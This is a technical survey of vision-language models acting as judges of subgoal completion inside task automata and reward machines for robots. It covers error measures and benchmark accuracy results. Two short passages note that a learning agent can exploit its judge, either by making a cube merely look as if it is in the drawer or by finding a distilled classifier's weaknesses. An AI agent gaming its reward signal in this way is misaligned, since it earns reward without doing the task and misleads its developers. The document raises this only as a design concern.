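# Vision-language models as judges of subgoal completion inside task automata

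## Task automata and the judge that tells them when a step is done

A task automaton is a finite set of task stages with rules for which observed events move the task from one stage to the next. Engineers use one when a job has several steps in a set order and the agent doing it, usually a robot or a simulated character, has to track its progress. The automaton can't observe the world itself, so another component has to report that the door is open or the cup is full. Increasingly, that component is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A model in this role, or a smaller image classifier doing the same work, is called a judge, and each answer it gives is called a verdict.

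A person can draw the task automaton on paper and check it by hand, but no one can check in this way the vision-language model that judges whether a step is done, and the model misjudges some images. Most of the hybrid system's problems come from combining the two.

### The drawer task as an automaton

A robot arm faces a cabinet, with a cube on the tabletop, and is given the instruction "open the drawer, put the cube in, close the drawer". The task can be drawn as a row of four circles, one for each stage, with arrows running left to right. In the start stage, $u_0$, nothing has happened yet. In $u_1$ the robot has opened the drawer, and in $u_2$ the cube is inside. In the accepting stage, $u_A$, the drawer is shut with the cube in it and the task is over. A designer may add a fifth circle, the rejecting stage $u_R$, for failures the robot cannot undo, such as the cube rolling off the table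 and out of reach.

Each arrow needs a condition built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. Three are enough here: *open* (the drawer is open), *in* (the cube is inside the drawer) and *lost* (the cube is out of reach). The arrow from $u_0$ to $u_1$ has the condition *open*, the next arrow has *open and in*, and the arrow into $u_A$ has *in and not open*. An arrow marked *lost* leads from every unfinished stage to $u_R$ and takes precedence over the others. If no condition holds, the automaton stays at its current stage.

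"Closed" has no separate proposition because it just means *not open*. The drawer is also closed before the robot has done anything, so looking at the drawer front is not enough to distinguish the first moment of the task from the last.

### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A reward machine is a task automaton that also pays out reward when it changes stage. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea. Their argument was that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see its structure and learn faster from it. In the notation of Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, which uses a vision-language model as the judge, a reward machine is a tuple

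$$\langle U, \mathcal{P}, \delta_u, \delta_r, u_0, u_A, u_R \rangle$$

Here $U$ is the finite set of stages and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of atomic propositions. The transition function $\delta_u: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$ takes the current stage and the set of propositions that are currently true, and returns the next stage. The reward function $\delta_r: U \times U \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for moving from one stage to another. The last three entries are the start stage, the optional accepting stage and the optional rejecting stage.

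The machine takes sets of propositions as input, but the environment supplies states or images. A labelling function $L: S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, which is not part of the tuple, maps each environment state to its label, the set of propositions that hold in it. After every action, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, the machine moves from $u$ to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))$, and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u, u')$.

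Definitions vary a little. In the 2018 version, a transition could return a function of states and actions instead of a number, which lets a designer penalize things like wasted motor force. The journal version, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), attached those functions to stages, added terminal stages, and let the labelling function use the previous state and the action as well as the new state. This last change lets a proposition record an event ("the robot has just picked up the cube") as well as a lasting condition.

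Suppose the drawer machine pays 1 for entering $u_A$ and 0 for everything else. A successful run might then go like this:

| Step | What happens | Label | Stage before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm approaches the shut drawer | { } | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | Drawer slides open | {open} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | Gripper carries the cube over | {open} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | Cube lands in the drawer | {open, in} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0 |
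| 4 | Arm starts to push the drawer | {open, in} | $u_2 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 5 | Drawer is shut | {in} | $u_2 \to u_A$ | 1 |

The label {open} appears at steps 1 and 2 but moves the machine only the first time. At step 5 the label is {in} and the reward is nonzero. If somebody had left the cube in the shut drawer the day before, the first label of the episode would also be {in}, but the machine would be in $u_0$, so it would not move and the reward would be 0. The world is in the same state in both cases but the rewards differ, so no function of the world's state alone can produce this reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward that depends on the history in this way is called non-Markovian.

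Adding the stage to the state removes the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues build a larger decision process whose states are pairs of an environment state and a stage. If $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the larger process has

$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

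The reward for each move now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, and any policy earns the same expected reward in the larger process as in the original task. An ordinary learning algorithm therefore works without modification, provided the agent chooses its actions based on the stage as well as on what it observes. The stage is a very compressed memory, though, and a reward machine can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. This covers sequences, loops, branches and "never do this" rules. A few extra stages are enough for "do it three times", but a reward that depends on an unlimited count needs some other memory.

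### The perfect-label assumption

All of this assumes the label is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues defined the machine's input as exactly the propositions that are true, and their test environments made those propositions easy to determine. In their office gridworld, the coffee event occurs when the agent stands on the coffee square. Their continuous environment was a box of bouncing coloured balls, and the network's input was a list of positions and velocities, from which a program can work out whether the agent has touched a ball. The labelling function was a few lines of code with access to the environment's true state.

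Most later work kept the assumption. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, observed that the vast majority of papers using reward machines or temporal logic in deep reinforcement learning did not consider labelling errors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, similarly complained that most methods that learn the machine itself from experience assume an oracle that detects every event perfectly. Reading labels from the simulator is also still normal in evaluation. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a robustness test for household robot policies, ties each subgoal of a long task to a condition on the simulator's internal state and checks them in order. That is sensible for a benchmark, where the simulator readily provides exact labels and the point is to measure the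 policy.

In the simulator, *open* is a comparison between the drawer's joint position and a threshold. In a real kitchen, that position is unavailable unless somebody fits a sensor to the drawer, and a camera image is a poor substitute. The gripper covers the handle at the moment of interest, and a drawer that is a centimetre ajar looks shut from the front. The cube also disappears from view when the drawer closes, just when the machine must confirm that it is inside. The simulated scene in Parac, Ardon and colleagues has the same drawer and cube, and their prompt gives the model the rule that a cube out of sight is in the drawer. That rule would fail in a room where cubes can roll behind furniture. In Li and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a rule about behaviour at a junction may be precise, but the car still has to determine the colour of the light and whether a pedestrian is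 present from obstructed cameras and laser scans.

They responded by letting the agent query an imperfect labeller, which could be a sensor, a trained classifier or a large pretrained model. In one small test, they gave rendered images of a driving gridworld to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to evaluate propositions described in words. With no training on the task, it was nearly as effective as a classifier they had trained on correct labels. This was a toy world with clean graphics, but the test showed that a general-purpose model could serve as the labeller.

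### What a judge returns

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The main forms of verdict come from using either the written answer or these probabilities.

The simplest judge answers yes or no. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes a typical one, a completion checker that receives one image from the robot's head camera and a written criterion. The VLA in the title is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into movements.

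A judge can also return a probability. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a video, states in the prompt that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and asks whether the statement is true. It then uses the log-probability of the token "True" rather than the answer the model would write. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trains a model for a similar readout. The model takes ten frames of an attempt, plus final frames from any extra cameras, and returns probabilities of success and failure from two tokens in a single pass.

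Other systems use the model to score progress. Generative Value Learning, or GVL, shows the model the frames of an episode in shuffled order and has it write a completion percentage for each. These written percentages can be much worse than scores taken from the model's internal token probabilities. On 497 successful robot episodes, Chen and colleagues measured how consistently each method's scores rose with time, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the written percentages reached 0.32 and the token probabilities 0.94. On a different collection of robot data, with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, the written percentages did better (0.57 against 0.43), possibly because Google's interface forces a chat format on the prompt. Chen and colleagues also warn that a score that rises over time does not prove that the model has understood the instruction.

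Some judges also return an explanation, a failure category or a suggested correction. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, argue that all these richer outputs rest on the same basic ability, which is telling whether the attempt succeeded. For a task automaton the point is fairly concrete. Its arrows respond to propositions being true or false, so if the judge returns a score, somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. (The alternative is to keep a probability for every stage, which needs more machinery.)

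Whatever form the automaton takes, it holds the memory and the order of the steps, and the judge handles perception. In the drawer task, the judge answers a narrow question about the present, such as "is the cube inside the drawer?", rather than whether the whole instruction has been carried out. The stage determines what the answer means. Current robot systems follow this pattern even when they do not use the word automaton. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the model assesses progress on the current substage only, and may let the robot continue, advance it to the next phase, or review the plan. The critic prompt in *MobiAgent* (2026) restricts the model to the active subtask and instructs it not to treat one finished subtask as success overall. Under the same prompt, a "close the drawer" step counts as done if the drawer is visibly shut, even if it was shut all along. This is harmless as long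 as something else has recorded that the robot opened the drawer and put the cube in first.

### Two errors and how to count them

A premature transition occurs when the judge wrongly marks a step as done and the automaton moves on. For example, while the gripper is holding the cube just above the open drawer, the judge returns yes for *in*, the automaton moves to $u_2$, and the robot starts closing an empty drawer. A missed completion occurs when the judge fails to detect that a step is done, so the automaton stays in its current state. If the drawer is open but the judge returns no, the robot keeps pulling the handle. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* describes both outcomes in a working system. A false yes ends a manipulation early and can spoil the subtasks after it, while an unconfirmed completion leaves the robot carrying on until a timeout.

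A missed completion is easier to recover from than a premature transition. If the judge misses that the drawer is open, its next correct verdict fixes the mistake, as long as the system keeps querying it and the drawer stays open. After a premature transition, the error carries into every later stage unless the designer has added a transition back to the earlier state.

A false yes from the judge usually causes a premature transition, but it causes a missed completion when the arrow's condition is negated. The last arrow of the drawer task fires on *not open*, so a false yes to "is the drawer open?" keeps it from firing, and a false no makes it fire too early. A judge that leans towards yes can therefore advance the task too soon at the first step and fail to advance it at the last.

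The standard measures describe the judge's verdicts, so they need translating in this way before they describe the automaton's behavior. Suppose a judge answers "is the cube inside the drawer?" for 200 images, 40 of which show the cube inside. It answers yes on 30 of those 40 and on 8 of the other 160.

- The true positive rate is how often the judge says yes when the proposition is true: 30/40, or 0.75. Recall is another name for it.
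- The false positive rate is how often it says yes when the proposition is false: 8/160, or 0.05.
- Precision is the share of yes verdicts that are right: 30/38, or 0.79.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones: (0.75 + 0.95)/2, or 0.85.

This judge's plain accuracy is 182/200, or 0.91, which overstates how good it is. A judge that always answered no would have a plain accuracy of 0.80 on the same images, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy because successes and failures are not equally common in all of their data.

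Precision depends on how rare the event is as well as on the judge. If the two rates stay the same but the proposition holds in only 10 images out of 1,000, about the frequency of the pickup events in one of the *RM-VLM* environments, the judge gives about 57 yes verdicts, of which seven or eight are right. Precision drops to about 0.13, so most of the signals reaching the automaton are wrong even though the false positive rate is low.

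The last measure, AUROC, applies to judges that return a score. It is the chance that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the threshold in use is a good one. If every success scored 0.4 and every failure 0.3, AUROC would be 1, yet a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would answer no every time. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful alongside AUROC. For *RoboJev*, Chen reports 95.2% balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.993 on 268 unseen episodes from one type of robot arm.

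Whether a hybrid of this kind is worth building depends on three questions. The first is whether the judge is right on the steps and in the scenes where the system will use it. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, developers typically treat its verdicts as ground truth and rarely check them extensively first. The second is whether an agent can exploit the judge. An agent in training is rewarded based on the verdicts, so making the cube look as if it is in the drawer earns the same reward as putting it there. The third is whether the automaton is still needed when a general-purpose model can take the whole video as input and answer a single question about the whole task.

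## Turning an instruction into an automaton and a list of questions

In the drawer example, a person chose the propositions, drew the arrows and assumed that something would report when each proposition held. Parac and Ardon give all of this work to general-purpose models. A language model reads the task descriptions and writes the propositions and the automaton. A vision-language model is then given recorded images and answers one question per proposition. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, in both roles. Writing the propositions and the automaton takes only a few calls, so a designer could use a stronger model for that step.

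They tested the method in three simulated environments with four tasks each. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid on which the agent visits coloured circles and triangles. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a drawer, a window, a cube, and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and the window. In MiniWorld-Pickup the agent moves around a 3D room in first-person view and picks up coloured boxes and balls.

### Choosing the propositions

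The language model receives a description of the scene and all four tasks, and returns one set of propositions for the whole environment. Because the tasks share propositions, they can also share labels. Once the vision-language model has marked when the drawer is open in a set of recordings, those labels can be used for every task that involves the drawer.

The prompt restricts what can be a proposition. No two propositions may be negations of each other, so "closed" is expressed as *not open*. None may count anything, because the automaton tracks progress. Each must describe something a task mentions, not just a step the robot needs along the way. The expert's reference list for OGBench-Scene has five propositions: drawer unlocked, window unlocked, drawer open, window fully open, and cube in the drawer. The list includes the locks because one of the four tasks is to close the drawer and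 window and lock them again.

The model sometimes divides the scene into propositions differently from the expert. For GeoGrid, the expert used three colours and two shapes, while the model wrote six propositions, one for each object. Either set is enough for the tasks, since "on a red object" means the same as "on the red circle or on the red triangle".

### One small automaton per sub-task

For each task, the model then writes a list of arrows. Each line gives the stage the arrow leaves, the stage it enters, a logical condition and a reward. If the task has sub-goals that the robot can pursue in any order, the model writes a separate automaton for each sub-goal, and a program combines the automata.

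For the instruction "Open both the drawer and the window", the scene description comes with a list of physical constraints, including that the robot must unlock the drawer before opening it. The prompt requires a separate stage for each precondition, so the drawer's automaton has three stages: locked, unlocked and open. Two arrows lead forward and two lead back, because the robot can also close the drawer or lock it again. Reaching the last stage gives a reward of 1 and leaving it gives −1, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer. The window's automaton looks the same.

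The combined automaton has nine stages, one for each pairing of a drawer stage with a window stage. The drawer, the window, or both can change between one label and the next, which gives about 40 arrows. A program can derive these from the eight arrows in the two small automata. A model that writes the combined automaton in one go has to get every arrow right, with conditions that never overlap.

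Parac and Ardon ran both methods ten times on each of the 12 tasks and compared the results with automata written by an expert. They counted two automata as equivalent if the same minimal label sequences, up to 15 labels long, complete the task in both.

| Environment | Single prompt, expert's propositions | One automaton per sub-task, expert's propositions | One automaton per sub-task, generated propositions |
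|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| OGBench-Scene | 10/40 | 40/40 | 38/40 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 37/40 | 40/40 | 36/40 |
| All | 87/120 | 120/120 | 114/120 |

The single prompt failed on every attempt at three of the four OGBench-Scene tasks. Those three have parts that the robot can do in either order, unlike the fourth, which is putting the cube in the drawer. But the single prompt succeeded on all ten attempts at a GeoGrid task that lets the agent visit the circle and the triangle of each colour in either order, so flexible order alone does not explain the failures. The three OGBench-Scene tasks are probably harder because drawers can close again. Their automata need backward arrows for every combination of stages, whereas the GeoGrid automaton needs none because nothing can undo a visit to a grid square.

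All six failures with generated propositions were malformed automata. In some, two arrows leaving the same stage had conditions that could hold at the same time. A program can detect such errors without a reference answer, so a designer could have it reject the automaton and ask the model for another.

Other models do about as well. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models to write a reward machine for each of the four GeoGrid tasks, five times per task. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, which requires visiting all six objects in a set colour order. The paper's own solution to that task has 10 stages and 18 arrows, and each of GPT-4o's attempts had one faulty arrow. The newer o3 got all 20 right, so writing the automaton is close to a solved problem for tasks of this size.

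These scores depend on a good deal of human preparation. The physical constraints supplied with the scene description include advice on designing the automaton. For MiniWorld-Pickup, they include an instruction to add an arrow to the rejecting stage for every out-of-order pickup when a task has a strict order. The results therefore show that a model can turn a careful description of an environment into automata, but not whether it could work out the constraints itself. The equivalence check also relied on Gemma to translate its own propositions into the expert's. Parac and Ardon trained all their agents with the expert's propositions and automata, so their experiments do not show how an agent would perform with generated ones.

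### Writing the questions

Each proposition needs a question, and the wording of the question decides what the labels mean. In GeoGrid and OGBench-Scene, a query to the vision-language model contains the following:

- the scene description
- one reference image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false
- the question, such as "Is the drawer open?"
- the frames of an episode, numbered and in order

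The model writes a short analysis of the visual evidence and then a 1 or a 0 for each frame. Parac and Ardon asked the model about one proposition at a time. On OGBench-Scene, they sent every tenth frame and interpolated the labels for the frames in between.

The scene description includes facts that a person would also need to be told: the left button belongs to the drawer and the right one to the window, a red handle means that the drawer or window is locked, and the drawer's front panel sits flush against the box when the drawer is closed. The reference images show what "open" and "shut" look like in this simulator.

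Some questions also need a rule for borderline cases. Without one, a model could reasonably label a half-open window as open and be marked wrong, because the image doesn't show how far open the simulator requires the window to be. The window question therefore includes the sentence "A partially open window does not count" and explains that the handle must be all the way down, near the buttons. Even with this rule, the window question produced the least accurate labels of the five questions.

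The images were also easier to judge than images from a real camera would be. Parac and Ardon rendered the recordings for the judge at 336 × 336 pixels with a transparent robot arm, so the gripper hid much less of the handle.

### Lasting conditions and momentary events

Some propositions, such as "the drawer is open", stay true until something changes them, while others, such as "the agent has just picked up a red object", describe events and are true for a single step. A lasting condition can lapse, so the automaton may need an arrow back to an earlier stage, which an event never requires. Parac and Ardon have the language model sort the propositions into these two classes in a further generation step. For each stage, the model also lists which lasting propositions are true on arrival and which could change at the next step. The method for keeping a belief over stages uses this output,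 which matched the expert's version in 119 of 120 runs.

The difference also matters for the questions. A judge that misses an open drawer can still catch it in the next frame. An event that lasts one step cannot be caught later, and a single frame does not show it. After a pickup in MiniWorld, the image has no box in it, which is also true whenever the agent turns away from a box.

In that environment, the model sees every frame of an episode and is asked at which frame the red box disappears, with −1 as the answer if it never does. The question includes a description of a pickup, in which the box is large and central in one frame and gone in the next, although the camera has not moved. A box that has merely gone out of view does not count. To cover pickups that are hard to see, the model should also count a pickup if the agent walks right up to the box and no later frame shows it again.

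Six questions of this kind, one per object, cover an episode. Parac and Ardon then shift each answer to the step of the agent's nearest pickup action within four frames. For example, if the model answers 212 for the red box and the agent performed the pickup action at step 211, "picked up a red object" and "picked up a box" are both true only at step 211.

The method works only on recordings, because the rule about later frames depends on how the episode continues. An agent still in the middle of an episode therefore needs a different judge. Episodes also have to fit into the model's context window of 262,144 tokens, and 8 of the 5,000 recordings were too long.

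### Distilling the verdicts into a small classifier

Running a vision-language model on every frame takes a lot of compute. Parac and Ardon report how many hours a single data-centre GPU took to label each environment's recordings once. They also had the model score progress towards each proposition, which roughly doubled the time.

| Environment | Steps recorded | Proposition labels | Progress scores | One offline training run |
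|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 46,890 | 30 GPU-hours | 30 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| OGBench-Scene | 1,000,000 (every tenth frame labelled) | 70 | 70 | 3 to 4 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 728,355 | 125 | 120 | 8.5 |

For offline training, in which the agent learns from recordings alone, this has to be done just once. All four tasks in an environment use the same labels, and only the automaton and the reward differ.

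Online training requires many more labels because the agent keeps producing new frames as it learns. An online run on GeoGrid takes 10 million steps, about 213 times as many as the recordings contain. At the same GPU time per frame, labelling one run would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, while the run itself takes about three. Parac and Ardon therefore distil the verdicts by training a small image classifier to reproduce them. On GeoGrid, the classifier predicts all five propositions from an image of 84 × 84 pixels. In MiniWorld, it compares two consecutive frames, and only at steps where the agent performs the pickup action. It needs no later frames, so it can run during the episode.

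The small classifier also supplies the labels for evaluating a finished policy, including one trained offline. So in practice, the agent's judge is a classifier trained to copy the vision-language model's verdicts. Overall, these classifiers were slightly more accurate than the verdicts they learned from, presumably because scattered errors average out in training, but they kept mistakes that the larger model makes consistently, such as those about the window. On GeoGrid, where the labels were nearly perfect, agents trained online with a distilled classifier ended up doing as well as agents whose classifier had learned from oracle labels. A distilled classifier could still have weaknesses that the vision-language model lacks, and an agent training online against it could find them.

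### Labels from code

A language model can write both an automaton and the program that checks its conditions. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the reward machine, a Python function for each event, and a short English instruction for each stage. One copy of the model generates these and another criticizes them over several rounds, and a person can step in. The functions read the simulator's internal state. The one for "has key", for example, checks whether the agent is carrying a key. The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's instruction along with its observation, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it with a red one in another task.

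With this help, agents solved tasks they could not otherwise learn. In one gridworld task, the agent must use a key to open a door and reach the key to a second door. The agent solved this task and two others of similar difficulty with near-perfect reward. An ordinary learning agent, a learning agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model choosing the actions itself made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, agents guided by a generated reward machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while agents rewarded only for the diamond made very little progress. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards improved success in most cases. The gridworld agents could also carry out an unseen task without further training if its steps resembled steps they had already learned.

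Creus Castanyer and colleagues report where people had to intervene. In one gridworld, the model had overlooked that the agent might drop the key. In another, its rewards were too far apart. On the robot tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object but not move it, until someone rescaled the rewards. They also tested open models of different sizes on 1,000 generated tasks and had another language model grade the results. Larger models were more reliable, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid automata than correct labelling code.

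Code of this kind gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run, but the answer can be wrong. One published function decides whether the agent has entered the goal room by checking whether it is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which works only if the goal room is there. The larger limitation is that the code needs access to the simulator's state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that an event could be a query to another model instead of a Python function, and *RM-VLM* in effect makes that substitution. In an early experiment with images from their own gridworlds, Creus Castanyer and colleagues rewarded an agent according to how well each image matched a description of the finished task, as scored by CLIP, an image-text model from 2021. The agent learned nothing, and they suspected that such abstract pictures were too unlike CLIP's training data. Gemma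 labels a similar grid almost without error, although it answers much narrower questions.

### Labels learned from examples

If the simulator's state is unavailable, a designer can instead train a classifier on recordings with correct labels. Li and colleagues do this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. For GeoGrid, they used 5,000 recordings of an agent acting at random. For DrawerWorld, a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes, they steered the robot by hand through 350 episodes and never handled more than one box per episode. The classifier learns which propositions hold in each state, and a second network learns how close each state is to making a proposition true or false. Any reward machine that uses the same propositions can then use both without further labels.

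Learning the propositions separately helped the agent learn to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed anyone doing so. Li and colleagues compared this approach with a network trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for whole tasks. In DrawerWorld, that network gave high rewards to behaviour that earned almost nothing under the true labels.

The approach depends on those correct labels, which Li and colleagues generated with a hand-written function inside the simulator. Outside a simulator, people would have to annotate the frames. The DrawerWorld observations were lists of positions, which make "is the box in the drawer?" much easier to answer than a camera image would. Each new proposition also requires new labels and more training, whereas a vision-language model needs only a new question. Parac and Ardon still use a small labelled set with their vision-language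 model to measure how often the judge errs on each proposition, because their belief over stages needs those rates.

Another line of research uses reward machines without a hand-built labelling function. *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili and colleagues, 2023) represents the machine as a probabilistic automaton to cope with noise. According to Parac and Ardon, Pannacci and colleagues (2026) have extended this to any task written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order, and their agents can handle new combinations of tasks in simple 2D environments without retraining. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili and colleagues, 2024) starts from a specification that gives only the structure of the task, with symbols that have no link to observations. Li and colleagues point out that such methods need someone to design a reward signal, a job that a reward machine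 with a working judge is meant to take over.

### Judging steps without training a policy

The systems described so far all use the labels to train an agent, whereas Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) use the automaton directly as the controller. According to Parac and Ardon, a language model builds the automaton, and an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects in an image from a text description, evaluates the propositions. A wrong verdict can still move this controller to the wrong stage, but it can't distort a reward because there is none.

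*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also works without training. A general-purpose vision-language model plans the task as an ordered list of subgoals, chooses the robot's movements and checks the outcome. Each subgoal has its own success criterion, written in words rather than drawn from a fixed vocabulary of propositions. For example, picking up an object requires evidence that the gripper is holding it, and carrying it somewhere requires evidence that the robot has arrived and still has the object. After each attempt, the system moves to the next subgoal, tries again or revises the rest of the plan.

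The system judges an attempt using the robot's measurements of its own position and gripper state as well as the model's verdict. If those measurements show that the robot has lost its grip on the object, the attempt can count as a failure before the model gives a verdict. The system therefore does not have to rely on a camera to tell whether the gripper is holding something, which cameras do poorly.

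Li and colleagues also tested the completion judgement separately, with 80 questions based on expert demonstrations in simulation. The model receives two views of the current moment, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the gripper. It must use only these images, the subgoal and the criterion, and answer without explanation, whereas *RM-VLM* has the model describe the visual evidence first. As in OGBench-Scene, much of the prompt explains conventions: "left" and "right" in a subgoal refer to the fixed camera's image, and a change in view caused by the gripper camera moving does not mean that an object has moved. In some cases where the correct answer is no, the scene does not match the subgoal at all. In others, the robot has been doing the right thing but has not finished, and a judge that only recognizes the activity will get these unfinished cases wrong.

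## How often judges are right about a finished step

How often a judge is right depends heavily on what it has to look for. Researchers have tested Gemma-4-31B, the model that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used throughout *RM-VLM*, on three very different kinds of image. On GeoGrid's coloured grid, 99.6% of its labels were correct. In the simulated robot scene, its accuracy ranged from 99.3% for "the cube is in the drawer" to 59.0% for "the window is fully open". On recordings of whole robot attempts, most of them real, Navasardyan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

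### Five questions about one scene

In the robot scene, the same model answered different questions about the same images. Parac, Ardon and colleagues report its accuracy, precision and recall for each proposition, and how often the proposition was true. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
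|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.98 | under 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 51.8% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

On the window question, Gemma did worse than a judge that always answers no, and its balanced accuracy was close to that of guessing. On the drawer question, Gemma recognized 90% of the open drawers but also called a third of the shut ones open, so it answered yes on about half of all frames, although the drawer was open in only a third of them. In the drawer task from the first section, this bias towards yes would cause errors at both the first and last steps.

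Parac, Ardon and colleagues do not analyse the causes, but the three easy questions each depend on the colour of a handle or on whether the cube is visible. The two hard questions are about how far a part has moved, which is difficult to judge from a small image taken at a fixed angle. Some of the errors may also come from the unclear line between shut and open. Interpolating the labels between every tenth frame must have added a few more errors around each change, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the cube labels were interpolated in the same way and were almost perfect.

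The 99.6% score on GeoGrid is a little less impressive than it looks, because a proposition there holds in only 6.3% of frames on average, and always answering no would score 93.7%. Gemma's precision was 94.5%, so about one yes in 18 was wrong. For "the agent is on a circle", nearly one in nine was wrong. Gemma's GeoGrid labels were still far better than its labels for the drawer and the window.

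### Whole attempts, mostly on real robots

*FailBench* is the broadest test of this kind of judge so far. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14, 12 real and two simulated. From these they took 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures. Each attempt has an instruction, the original collectors' outcome label and usually a video, although two of the collections provide only start and end images. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

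Three quarters of the failures in *FailBench* happened naturally while a robot policy or a human operator was attempting the task. Most earlier benchmarks use failures that somebody staged or created by editing a successful recording. A detector can do well on edited recordings by learning to recognize traces of the editing. Earlier benchmarks also tended to cover a single collection, where the robot, camera position and definition of success never change. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on one such benchmark. It averaged 0.69 across the *FailBench* sources.

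The evaluation covered 13 detectors: six general-purpose models, two models trained for general robot work, and five specialists trained to detect failures or score attempts. Each detector received the instruction and the recording, then judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives the mean balanced accuracy over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, and the scores on the sources where detectors did best and worst on average.

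| Detector | Type | Mean | Easiest source (RoboFAC) | Hardest source (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | general | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | specialist | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
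| RoboReward-8B | specialist | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robot-trained | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | specialist | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robot-trained | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | general | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | specialist | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | specialist | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The best detector is wrong about one time in four. The spread between sources is just as important for anyone choosing a judge, because the same model can be nearly perfect on one collection and close to guessing on another. Gemini and Gemma do not even have the same strong points. On a collection of bin-to-bin picking, Gemini scored 0.89 and Gemma 0.67, while on a large collection of human-operated robot tasks Gemma led by 0.71 to 0.60. (The picking collection contributes only 13 successes, so its scores are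 rough.)

The two simulated sources were only about 1.3 points easier on average than the real ones, and the detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both.

### Contact is harder to see than movement

No detector scored above 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, a set of recordings of a person steering a robot arm through assembly work on a standard task board. Success often depends on whether a part is fully seated or the gripper holds it firmly, and the visible evidence for this may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

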